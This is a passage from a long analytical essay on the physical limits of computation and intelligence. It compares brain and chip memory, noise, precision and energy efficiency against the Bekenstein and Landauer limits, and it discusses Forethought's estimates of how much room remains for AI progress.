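where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. His reasoning started from black holes. If an object could hold more than this, someone could drop it into a black hole and reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

An average human brain has a mass of 1.4 kilograms and a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. A sphere of that volume has a radius of 6.9 centimetres, and the brain's mass is equivalent to 1.26 × 10¹⁷ joules of energy (mc²). For that radius and energy, the Bekenstein bound on information is about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits.

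No brain-like object could come close to that bound. Only black holes are known to reach it, and one with a radius of 6.9 centimetres would have nearly eight times the mass of the Earth. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits if all its mass turned into radiation, but it would then be exploding. His version made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each nucleus, would hold about 10²⁵ bits.

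DNA is a more practical comparison, since cells already use it to store information. Each base pair has four possible values, so it holds 2 bits, and a pair weighs about 10⁻²¹ grams. DNA with the mass of a brain could therefore hold about 2.6 × 10²⁴ bits, though reading it takes hours and a real system would need spare copies. Ordinary memory cards store information much less densely than DNA but still compare well with the brain. A 2-terabyte microSD card measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, so about 8,000 of them, holding 16,000 terabytes in total, would fit in the volume of a brain.

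| Store | Bits |
|---|---|
| What a person retains over a lifetime (Thomas Landauer) | About 10⁹ |
| Memory of one 80-gigabyte chip | 6.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Facts or random text in a model with a trillion parameters | 2–3.6 × 10¹² |
| Strengths of the synapses in a human cortex | About 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory cards filling the volume of a brain | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| DNA with the mass of a brain | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | About 10²⁵ |
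| Bekenstein bound for a brain-sized object | 2.5 × 10⁴² |

The memory cards hold nearly 90 times as much as the synapses, but this somewhat overstates their advantage, because synapses also calculate, which memory cards don't. The roughly 1,000 chips in Cannell's estimate are a better comparison for a machine that has to use its memory at high speed. Those chips take up far more room than a brain, so the brain still packs memory and calculation together more tightly.

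### Why neurons are noisy

A neuron produces its electrical pulses with ion channels, proteins in its outer membrane that open to let charged atoms through. They are small enough for random thermal motion to open or close them, so a change in voltage only alters the probability that a channel is open.

Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin on the trade-off behind this: "information, noise and energy are inextricably linked." A channel with a stiffer "spring" would open by accident less often, but the neuron would spend more energy opening it when needed. Neurons save energy by using sensitive channels, then compensate for the errors by combining the responses of many channels to determine whether to fire.

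Averaging across channels works less well in a thin axon, which has fewer of them. If channels open independently, noise relative to the signal is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so an axon with a hundredth as many channels is ten times as noisy. Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, where one channel that opens by accident can set off a pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Evolution therefore can't fit many more neurons into a skull by making axons thinner.

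Synapses add more noise. When a pulse arrives, a synapse often releases none of the chemical that carries the signal onward. If the probability of release is p, averaging the randomness down to a relative variation of v takes (1 − p)/(pv²) pulses. For p = 0.1 and the 8.3% variation that Bartol and colleagues measured, this is about 1,300 pulses, or 22 minutes at one pulse per second. A synapse's strength can therefore be precisely adjusted even though no single signal carries that precision.

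The same physics affects transistors. The Scientific American article, written when the latest transistors measured 22 nanometres, warned that at about 10 nanometres a single stray boron atom would make a transistor unpredictable. Manufacturers have since changed the shape of transistors so that they depend much less on such atoms. Evolution has less freedom to redesign its parts because every intermediate animal has to survive. The noise limit on axons is therefore good evidence for a ceiling on brains made of neurons, but not for a ceiling at a similar level on machines.

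### Exact copies and error correction

Digital circuits avoid most noise by allowing only two values. A circuit might treat any voltage below half a volt as 0 and any above as 1, then send out a clean 0 or 1, so small disturbances disappear at every step instead of adding up. An analogue device that passed a value along 10,000 times, with a random error of 1% each time, would end up with an error about as large as the value itself.

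Some errors still get through, but a machine can make them as rare as needed by storing extra bits. Suppose each stored bit has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping. If the machine keeps three copies and takes a majority vote, the result is wrong only when at least two copies flip, which happens about 3 times in a million. Five copies reduce this to about 1 in 100 million. Practical methods need far fewer extra bits. Server memory commonly adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to repair any single wrong bit.

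Brains also reduce errors by combining the signals of many ion channels, but they have no exact copy of a memory to check against. Digital storage makes it possible to copy everything a network has learned, and it lets a program take billions of steps without drifting from its instructions. A standard 64-bit number has about 16 decimal digits of precision, while a synapse with 26 distinguishable sizes has fewer than two. Machines are therefore much better than brains at long exact calculations, but this advantage matters less for the calculations neural networks do.

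### When less precision is better

A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, fewer than the 26 sizes a synapse can have. Companies still run neural networks on 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers, which works because rounding errors partly cancel. If a network adds 10,000 positive products of similar size, each with a random error of 10%, the total is off by about 0.1%. The errors cancel less well when positive and negative products offset each other, but a network can adjust to the rounding during training.

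Numbers stored in fewer bits take up less memory and move faster, which matters because moving data is often the bottleneck. Arithmetic on them also needs fewer transistors. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 4-bit arithmetic runs up to four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Using higher precision gives up this speed, and models gain little from the extra digits. Morris and colleagues found that doubling precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

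To make 4 bits enough, the chip stores numbers in small blocks that share a scale factor. Each 4-bit value can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a positive or negative sign. If the largest number in a block is 0.006, a scale of 0.001 lets the chip represent 0.006, 0.004, 0.003 and so on. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers. A rival format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32, so one unusually large number makes more of the other numbers less precise.

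For a machine with fixed memory, the best precision balances the number of parameters against how much each can store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that converting a trained model to 8-bit numbers did not reduce the 2 bits of facts it stored per parameter, but converting it to 4-bit numbers cut this to 0.7. The table applies their results to the 80-gigabyte chip, assuming parameters fill its memory.

| Precision | Parameters that fit | Facts stored per parameter | Facts stored in total |
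|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40 billion | 2 bits | 8 × 10¹⁰ bits |
| 8-bit | 80 billion | 2 bits | 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits |
| 4-bit | 160 billion | 0.7 bits | 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits |

By this measure 8 bits is best. But the 4-bit figure comes from one method of rounding the numbers in a finished model, and a model trained with 4-bit numbers from the start might store more. The best precision also depends on the test. In 2022, Dettmers and a colleague compared models by general test scores and found that 4 bits usually made the best use of a fixed amount of memory.

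### How low can precision go?

Training at low precision is harder than running a finished model at low precision, because training consists of many tiny adjustments that coarse rounding can wipe out. Researchers have still made 4-bit training work on fairly large models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of text. It concludes that some layers must stay at higher precision for models of this size to recover their accuracy.

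*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much 4-bit training raises a model's loss. After 160 billion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model trained mostly in NVFP4, with its last four blocks of layers at 16 bits, had a loss 0.87% higher than the same model trained entirely at 16 bits. The gap was 1.34% with NVFP4 throughout and about 2% to 4% with the other methods. These figures come from a single batch of text at the end of each run, so small differences between methods may be noise.

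A gap of 0.87% is about 0.02 in loss. Under the scaling law DeepMind published in 2022, closing it would take roughly a third more compute. The conversion is rough because the law comes from different models and text, but it suggests that 4-bit training is worthwhile if it makes the whole run more than about a third faster.

However, average loss can hide damage to rare knowledge. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) estimates that small models needed 1.32 times as much training to learn rare facts in NVFP4 as in 16-bit numbers, and 1.61 times as much in MXFP4. The estimate for 8-bit numbers was 1.11 times, too small an increase to distinguish reliably from none. Even when the NVFP4 and 16-bit models had the same overall loss, the NVFP4 models needed 1.25 times as much training to learn rare facts. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a similar effect in already trained models. After heavy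 rounding, small models still wrote rare words they could no longer define.

Dettmers did much of the early work on low-precision models, and Nvidia built some of his findings into Blackwell. He left the field in August 2024, partly because research was "hitting diminishing returns," he wrote in January 2026. He also counts the move to 4-bit numbers among the one-time gains in hardware.

He is right that little room remains. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a model four times smaller, and going from 4 bits to 1, the least a stored number can use, could make it at most four times smaller again. The gain would be smaller for storing facts, because a 1-bit parameter can't hold the 2 bits of facts that an 8-bit one does, so a model would need more parameters to store as much. But developers had not yet achieved all the gains from 4-bit numbers when he left, and the training methods of October 2026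 show that they were still working out how to do so.

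## Energy use: the brain, current chips and the thermodynamic limit

Storing and moving fewer bits also saves energy. Claims that the brain has already reached a physical limit are usually about energy. A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, while a single AI chip can use 1,000. To judge whether either is close to the maximum possible efficiency, we need to know the minimum energy a step of computation requires.

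### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out such a minimum in 1961. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1. The cell no longer shows which value it had. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different pasts can't lead to exactly the same present. The difference must survive in the random motion of the surrounding atoms.

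The cell had two possible states and now has one, so the number of possible states of its surroundings must at least double. Doubling that number raises entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At temperature T, this means that the surroundings receive heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 0.018 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). One joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

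Physicists in France and Germany first measured this heat in 2012. In 2016 another team flipped a tiny magnetic bit with 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, 44% above the minimum.

Because the limit is proportional to temperature, the minimum heat released per erasure is a hundredth as much at 3 kelvin as at room temperature. On Earth, running a computer that cold saves no energy, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat out. A perfect refrigerator that takes heat Q from a cold temperature T₁ releases Q × T₂/T₁ at room temperature T₂. A release of kT₁ ln 2 inside the computer therefore becomes kT₂ ln 2 outside it, which is the minimum for a computer at room temperature.

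### Why reliable and fast operations cost more

A stored bit needs an energy barrier between 0 and 1, or the random motion of atoms will flip it. For a barrier of energy E, the chance of such a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT) per operation, so every additional 0.06 eV makes errors ten times rarer. The table applies this formula to a chip that performs 5 × 10¹⁹ switching operations per second, the rate estimated earlier for 100 billion transistors.

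| Barrier | Chance of an error per operation | Errors on the whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 eV | 2% | 10¹⁸ per second |
| 0.5 eV | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10¹¹ per second |
| 1 eV | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 800 per second |
| 1.5 eV | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ | One every four days |

A reliable chip therefore needs barriers of 1 to 1.5 eV, or 55 to 85 times the Landauer limit, unless it uses extra circuits to correct errors. Conventional chips turn all of this energy into heat, because they represent a 1 by electric charge and drain the charge away to change it to a 0. Current chips also use far more charge than they need. Cannell estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that a 2021 graphics chip moves a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switches, when one might be enough.

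Erasing a bit in a finite time takes more energy than the Landauer limit, which applies only to infinitely slow erasure. In 2020 Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and John Bechhoefer showed that the extra energy is inversely proportional to the time taken, so halving the time doubles the extra energy.

### FLOP per joule at the Landauer limit

Forethought converts the limit into FLOP/J by counting the bits that each FLOP erases. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, plus a few more in intermediate steps. Forethought rounds this to 10 erasures per FLOP, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. It estimates that current chips achieve 10¹³ FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit.

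That chip figure is slightly high for 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates its B200 chip, announced in 2024, at 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s and 1,000 watts, or 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP/J, which widens the gap with the thermodynamic limit to 6.8 orders of magnitude. A chip ten times as efficient would still be almost 6 orders of magnitude from the limit. With 4-bit numbers, the B200 is twice as fast and nearly reaches Forethought's figure.

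The number of erasures per FLOP is also uncertain, but it changes the result less. Takahashi estimates in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) that a FLOP on N-bit numbers erases between N bits in an ideal design and N log N bits in a more realistic one. For 8-bit numbers this is 8 to 24 bits, so the limit could be less than half of Forethought's figure.

Takahashi concludes that physics allows an affordable device that computes as much as a brain, but that going far beyond human performance on conventional digital computers would take a lot of energy. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the Landauer limit. He uses 10-bit numbers and puts the minimum at about 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, although his own formula gives at most 10⁻¹⁹. Even at the higher figure, the 10¹⁶ operations per second he attributes to the brain would need only 0.01 watts. At that rate,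 a machine using 10 watts, as the brain does, could perform a thousand times as many operations.

### How much room present chip technology has left

Ordinary chips, which are built from silicon transistors using a standard technology called CMOS, can't get close to the Landauer limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated for Epoch AI how efficient these chips could become. Nearly all the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them, so the estimate adds up the energy used for both in one 4-bit FLOP.

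A bare circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which roughly 10% switch at any time. An ideal chip might therefore switch only 30 transistors per FLOP, but real chips also need control circuits, so Ho and colleagues allow for 30 to 3,000. They estimate that each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. At the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, a FLOP takes 300 switches at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules in total.

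The energy for the wires is

E = C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance per metre of wire (the charge it takes up per volt), L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per FLOP and V the voltage. The middle values are 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ farads per metre, 49 nanometres, 300 wires and 0.24 volts, which again give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Lowering the voltage would help most, because it enters the formula squared. In theory transistors still work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage the current through a transistor that is on is only about four times the current through one that is off. Ho and colleagues consider anything below 0.1 volts unrealistic.

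They then sampled values from across all the ranges and got a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP/J. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP/J, or 207 times what Nvidia's H100 chip achieved in 2023. The uncertainty is about a factor of 5 in each direction, so the possible improvement over the H100 could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

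The B200 is about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves room for a further improvement of about 130-fold. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics chips. At that rate, the remaining room for improvement would run out in the early 2040s.

This maximum is still about four orders of magnitude below the Landauer limit for 4-bit numbers. Each switch uses about 60 times the minimum energy, and a FLOP takes about 300 switches when about 5 erasures would be enough. Wires account for most of the remaining gap. Of Forethought's 6 orders of magnitude for better chips, present technology might therefore deliver about 2, and the other 4 would need a different technology. Ho and colleagues leave out several candidates for this, including analogue circuits, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory.

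### Reversible computing

The most radical candidate is reversible computing, which avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing information. Ordinary addition replaces two numbers, a and b, with their sum, which isn't enough to recover them. A reversible adder outputs a and a + b, so subtracting a gives b. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to extend this to whole programs. The computer runs the program and keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer, then runs the program backwards until the intermediate results are gone. This takes at least twice as many steps and a lot of extra memory.

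The circuits also have to recover the energy they use to represent each bit. Abruptly charging a wire of total capacitance C to a voltage V turns half of the supplied energy, ½CV², into heat. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the loss is only about (RC/t) × CV², where R is the wire's resistance. When t is 100 times RC, the loss is a fiftieth of that from abrupt charging. A chip that runs ten times slower loses about a tenth as much energy per operation, but doing the same work in the same time takes ten times as many chips.

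According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Buying nine more chips to save most of that electricity would cost far more than it saves unless chips become much cheaper. Reversible computing could become attractive once conventional chips stop improving and electricity makes up most of the cost.

Few researchers have worked on reversible computing. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert says his colleagues mostly ignore it because they see it as "a non-starter". Cannell wrote in 2023 that the field consisted of roughly one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Frank has since joined a startup, Vaire Computing, which reported in 2025 that a silicon test chip had recovered part of the energy in its circuits.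 That supports the principle, but a test chip is far from a processor that could compete with Nvidia's. Forethought says only that reversible computing could conceivably raise the limit, and leaves it out of its figure of 6 orders of magnitude.

### Where the brain falls on this scale

We know the brain's power use fairly well, but not how much it computes. Cannell estimates about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he adds that a chip might need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to do the same work because it also processes connections that are silent at that moment. Joseph Carlsmith compared many estimates in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Those based on the brain's known mechanisms mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

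The table divides these estimates by 10 to 20 watts and compares the results with the B200's 4.5 × 10¹² 8-bit FLOP/J.

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Brain's efficiency (FLOP/J) | Comparison with the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ to 10¹² | Chip 5 to 9 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² to 10¹³ | Brain 1 to 2 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | Brain 11 to 22 times as efficient |
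| 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | Brain 110 to 220 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | Brain 1,100 to 2,200 times as efficient |

The chip is more energy-efficient than the brain on the lowest estimate of the brain's computation and far less efficient on the highest. For future conventional chips, Ho and colleagues calculate a maximum equivalent to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/J. Such chips could eventually be at least 10 times as efficient as the brain if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but could never match it if it performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

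These figures overstate the chip's efficiency because they are based on its peak arithmetic rate and exclude most of the energy used to move data to and from memory. Even the most favourable estimate of the brain's efficiency is less than a thousandth of the Landauer limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

The thermodynamic limit also gives an upper bound on how much the brain computes. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second, or 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s if each FLOP takes 10 erasures. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that such a bound is like limiting the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election to the population of the world. He still found it useful against the view that we have no idea how much the brain computes.

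Another physicist, Jess Riedel, thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the thermodynamic limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*). He mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

### Is the brain a million times worse than it could be?

The most detailed dispute about the brain's efficiency began with a 2021 passage by Yudkowsky, which Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. Yudkowsky starts with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel. It is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. Neurons are much younger, and after each signal they have to pump thousands of ions back across every stretch of their membranes. He concludes that the brain uses roughly half a million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires for what it computes,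 and that machines could therefore think with far less.

The enzyme is probably a little less efficient than he supposed. APS Physics reports calculations that put one of its two parts at 50–85% efficiency and the other at 70–85%. This difference hardly matters compared with a factor of half a million.

Yudkowsky's factor depends on how many bit erasures each synaptic operation counts as. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, each uses 10⁻¹³ joules, about 34 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. The ratio falls to half a million only if each operation counts as about 70 erasures.

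Cannell replies that making the brain a million times more energy-efficient would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation. He rounds this to 1 eV, though it is closer to 0.6. A conventional computer needs about that much energy to switch one bit reliably, and he thinks a synapse does far more than switch once. It stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts the strength as the brain learns.

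Cannell assumes that the more precise synapses multiply with the equivalent of 8-bit precision, or 256 levels. Synapses are analogue, meaning they represent a number by a physical quantity, here the number of ions that cross a membrane. As with the ion channels described earlier, the relative error for N ions is about 1/√N, so keeping it to one part in 256 takes 256², or about 65,000 ions. His own formula gives about 100,000, which he says matches estimates of the number that cross during a typical signal. The minimum energy is then about 6,000 eV per multiplication, or 0.1 watts for 10¹⁴ multiplications per second.

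Cannell argues that an ordinary wire loses about one unit of switching energy for every nanometre a bit travels, so wiring uses more energy than switching. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of wiring, which at 10 bits per second would use about 1 watt. The brain runs on 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about an order of magnitude of the best possible energy use for its size.

### DaemonicSigil's answer

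A writer known as DaemonicSigil disputed all three parts of this calculation in 2023, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. The first part is the energy needed for reliability. A high energy barrier keeps a bit from flipping by accident, but physics doesn't require a computer to lose the barrier's energy when it erases the bit. The computer could lower the barrier slowly, push the bit to 0 and raise the barrier again, recovering most of the energy, much as a counterweight recovers most of the work of lifting a gate. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the memory is. DaemonicSigil points out that Frank, whose paper Cannell cites for the higher energy figure, says so later in the same paper.

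DaemonicSigil also rejects the analogue multiplication. Brains may have evolved to multiply this way, but a machine can multiply digitally, and erasing two 8-bit numbers takes at most 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV.

Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so wiring has no minimum energy use. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconducting wires can carry signals with very little loss, and some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

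| | Cannell | DaemonicSigil |
|---|---|---|
| Energy that keeps a bit stable | Lost at every switch | Mostly recoverable |
| One 8-bit multiplication | About 6,000 eV | At most 0.32 eV |
| Moving a bit | Costs energy for every nanometre | Free in principle |
| Minimum power for 10¹⁴ multiplications per second | About 0.1 watts, plus 1 watt for wiring | About 5 microwatts |

On DaemonicSigil's assumptions, the brain's 10 watts are 2 million times the minimum, so Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is, if anything, low. On Cannell's assumptions, they are about 10 times the minimum. Both start from the same power and the same number of operations, but DaemonicSigil uses the limit set by the laws of physics, while Cannell uses the best that anyone could build with irreversible switches and lossy wires.

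Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, the only kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He considers superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. He considers light too bulky for the short connections on a chip, because its wavelength is about a thousand times that of an electron. He also objected that the 0.32 eV figure leaves out the switches and wiring inside a real multiplier.

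DaemonicSigil is right about thermodynamics, and a million-fold improvement in energy efficiency would break no known law. But Cannell's figure of 6,000 eV per 8-bit FLOP holds up well for conventional hardware. He started from ions, while Ho and colleagues started from digital transistors and calculated a maximum efficiency that works out at about 5,300 eV per 8-bit FLOP.

Cannell's conclusion that the brain is near the conventional limit is less secure, because it depends on how precise synapses are and how long their wiring has to be. The rat synapses described earlier had about 26 distinguishable sizes, and representing 26 levels takes only about 700 ions. That would cut the energy for a multiplication about a hundredfold. He expects the average energy to stay high because the most precise synapses dominate it. The 1 watt estimate for wiring is also based on the brain's actual layout,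 and he allows that a smaller brain with shorter wires could save more energy.

Other critics objected that Cannell estimates the energy needed to do everything synapses do, when thinking may not require all of it. Energy calculations can't settle this objection. Engineers can often remove many of the connections in a trained neural network with little effect on its answers, and the same might be true of a brain. A brain could therefore carry out each operation efficiently but perform more operations than thinking requires.

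Cannell's aim was also narrower than the title of DaemonicSigil's reply suggests. He was arguing against a sudden jump in ability on existing chips. Rewriting software doesn't change how much energy a transistor needs, so the limits of conventional chips apply to that scenario, but not to the question of how far machines could eventually improve.

### Limits on bodies

Tim Dettmers argues that the energy demands of pregnancy already put human intelligence at a physical boundary. Pregnancy does seem close to a metabolic limit. In 2019 Caitlin Thurber, Herman Pontzer and colleagues estimated that people can sustain at most about 2.5 times their resting energy use for months at a time, and put pregnancy at about 2.2 times. A mother might be unable to support a fetus with a much larger brain.

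But this limits brain size at birth, and the human brain more than triples in mass afterwards. The limit also depends on the size of the mother. Cannell gives elephants about 250 billion neurons in total, compared with about 80 billion for humans, and gives long-finned pilot whales about 37 billion in the neocortex, compared with 20 billion for humans. These animals are not more intelligent than people, so a limit on brain size isn't the same as a limit on ability.

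Unlike a brain, a machine does not depend on food, so it can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, an equally efficient machine using 20 kilowatts could compute a thousand times as much. That power would cost $2 an hour at the industrial price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues use. For this reason, one reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory, whatever its efficiency.

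An old forum comment by tim_dettmers argues from density instead, describing the brain as many orders of magnitude denser in computation than any classical computer we will ever design and predicting that silicon packed that tightly would overheat. Heat limits density, as Cannell also argues, but chip cooling systems can remove much more heat than blood can. By Cannell's figures, the brain gives off about 1,000 watts per square metre of surface. An H100 gives off 700 watts from 814 square millimetres, about 860 times as much per unit area.

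Arle's "Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis" (2025) faces the same difficulty. An asymptote is a level that a curve approaches but never passes, so the thesis bears on AI only if someone can say how high that level is and why it would apply to machines. A mother's metabolism sets a fairly low limit, but only for animals that develop inside their mothers. The Landauer limit applies to every machine that erases information, and it allows at least a thousand times as much computation per joule as the table's highest estimate for the brain.

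## How much ability the remaining room could buy

To find out how much ability the remaining room could add, we need to know its total size and how much a system improves with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

### Forethought's totals

Forethought adds up its estimates for software, chip technology and chip production. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) converts the totals into "GPT-sized" jumps. Each jump is a thousandfold increase in effective compute, roughly the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

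| What improves | Orders of magnitude | GPT-sized jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, on fixed hardware | 12 | 4 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 6 |
| Both, plus chip production with energy captured on Earth | 23 | About 8 |
| Both, plus chip production with all the Sun's energy | 32 | About 11 |

The estimate for chip production is an estimate of how much more energy AI chips could use. Data centres use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and 10–20% of that goes to AI, so AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the total. Forethought supposes that this share could grow 100-fold, to 10–30%. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these give a factor of 300,000, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's output in space would add a factor of a billion, or 9 more orders of magnitude.

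The 3,000-fold step is extreme. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that would be 60,000 terawatts, about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Capturing that much sunlight would leave little room for farms or forests.

The three kinds of progress also take different amounts of time. Davidson and colleagues put the main delay for software at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. New chip technology takes many months to reach data centres, and new chip factories take years to build.

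### Can the gains be added?

Adding orders of magnitude means multiplying the gains. If better software and better chips each make a system 10 times as efficient, the combined gain is a factor of 100. This holds only if the software helps as much on the new chips as on the old ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute, and describes two ways better software could change that line. If it raises the whole line, small and large training runs gain equally, and the remaining room in hardware and software can be added together. If it makes the line steeper, large runs can gain more, and the room in software depends on how much hardware there is.

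Past progress looks more like the second case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports an estimate that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 as training compute grew, but only 155 times for training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Software gains also overlap with one another, as the experiments with small language models showed.

Forethought's figure of 12 for software may contain similar overlaps. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, list seven ways to learn more efficiently than a brain. Multiplying their highest guesses gives 14 orders of magnitude, which they reduce to 10, partly because they may have counted some gains twice. In the paper's online discussion, one author says the guesses came from interviews and calls them "especially speculative".

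A single input that doesn't improve can also limit the gains from improving the others. Suppose a chip uses 90% of its energy for arithmetic and 10% for moving data. If engineers made the arithmetic a million times as efficient but couldn't improve the data movement, the chip would become only about 10 times as efficient. Training data could be another limit. Under DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with a million times as much compute needs a thousand times as much text.

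Some of the limits may also be impossible to reach together. A chip approaches the Landauer limit only by working very slowly, so combining the lowest energy use with high speed would require far more chips. Forethought's figure for chip production includes the energy to run those chips but not the materials to make them.

The sum could also be too low. Davidson and colleagues expect better chips to create new room for software designed for them, and much more compute might make whole families of methods worth using for the first time. Forethought also leaves out reversible computing. But these possibilities all require more or better hardware. On a fixed machine, the relevant figure is the 12 for software, and there is reason to expect less because software gains depend on scale.

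Davidson and Houlden add that their estimate is about getting more ability from the same training compute. They think there could be much less room to cut the compute needed for a given ability, because nobody could train a generally capable AI with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single token. Twelve orders of magnitude in software therefore means that a data centre could do what would take a trillion such data centres with today's methods, though it doesn't mean that a phone could replace the data centre.

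### What does a factor of ten buy?

Researchers can measure the gain directly on a single test. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* covers GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase in training compute raised scores by around 12 percentage points. At that rate, about six tenfold increases would take a model from guessing to a perfect score, after which the test could not measure further improvement.

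One attempt to avoid this problem, published in 2026, converts compute into IQ, a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. According to this argument, ability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds very roughly 50 IQ points, with a stated range of 25 to 100.

The conversion compares the widths of two S-curves. As effective compute grows, AI models' scores on a typical test rise from 10% to 90% over about one order of magnitude. On some IQ tests, a person's chance of answering a particular question correctly follows a similar curve, rising from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If the two curves describe the same thing, one order of magnitude of effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points.

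For example, suppose people with an IQ of 95 have a 10% chance of solving a puzzle, and people with an IQ of 145 have a 90% chance. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP also solves it 10% of the time and one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP solves it 90% of the time, then using ten times as much training compute improved performance on this puzzle as much as 50 extra IQ points would for a person.

On this view, exponential growth in compute produces only steady growth in ability, but that can still have large effects. A gain of 50 points can raise a system's success rate on a problem from 10% to 90%, which multiplies the odds of success by 81. A gain of 100 points multiplies the odds by 81², or 6,561, enough to raise the success rate from 1.2% to 98.8%. At 50 points per factor of ten, a 100-point gain takes 100 times as much effective compute.

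### Problems with the conversion

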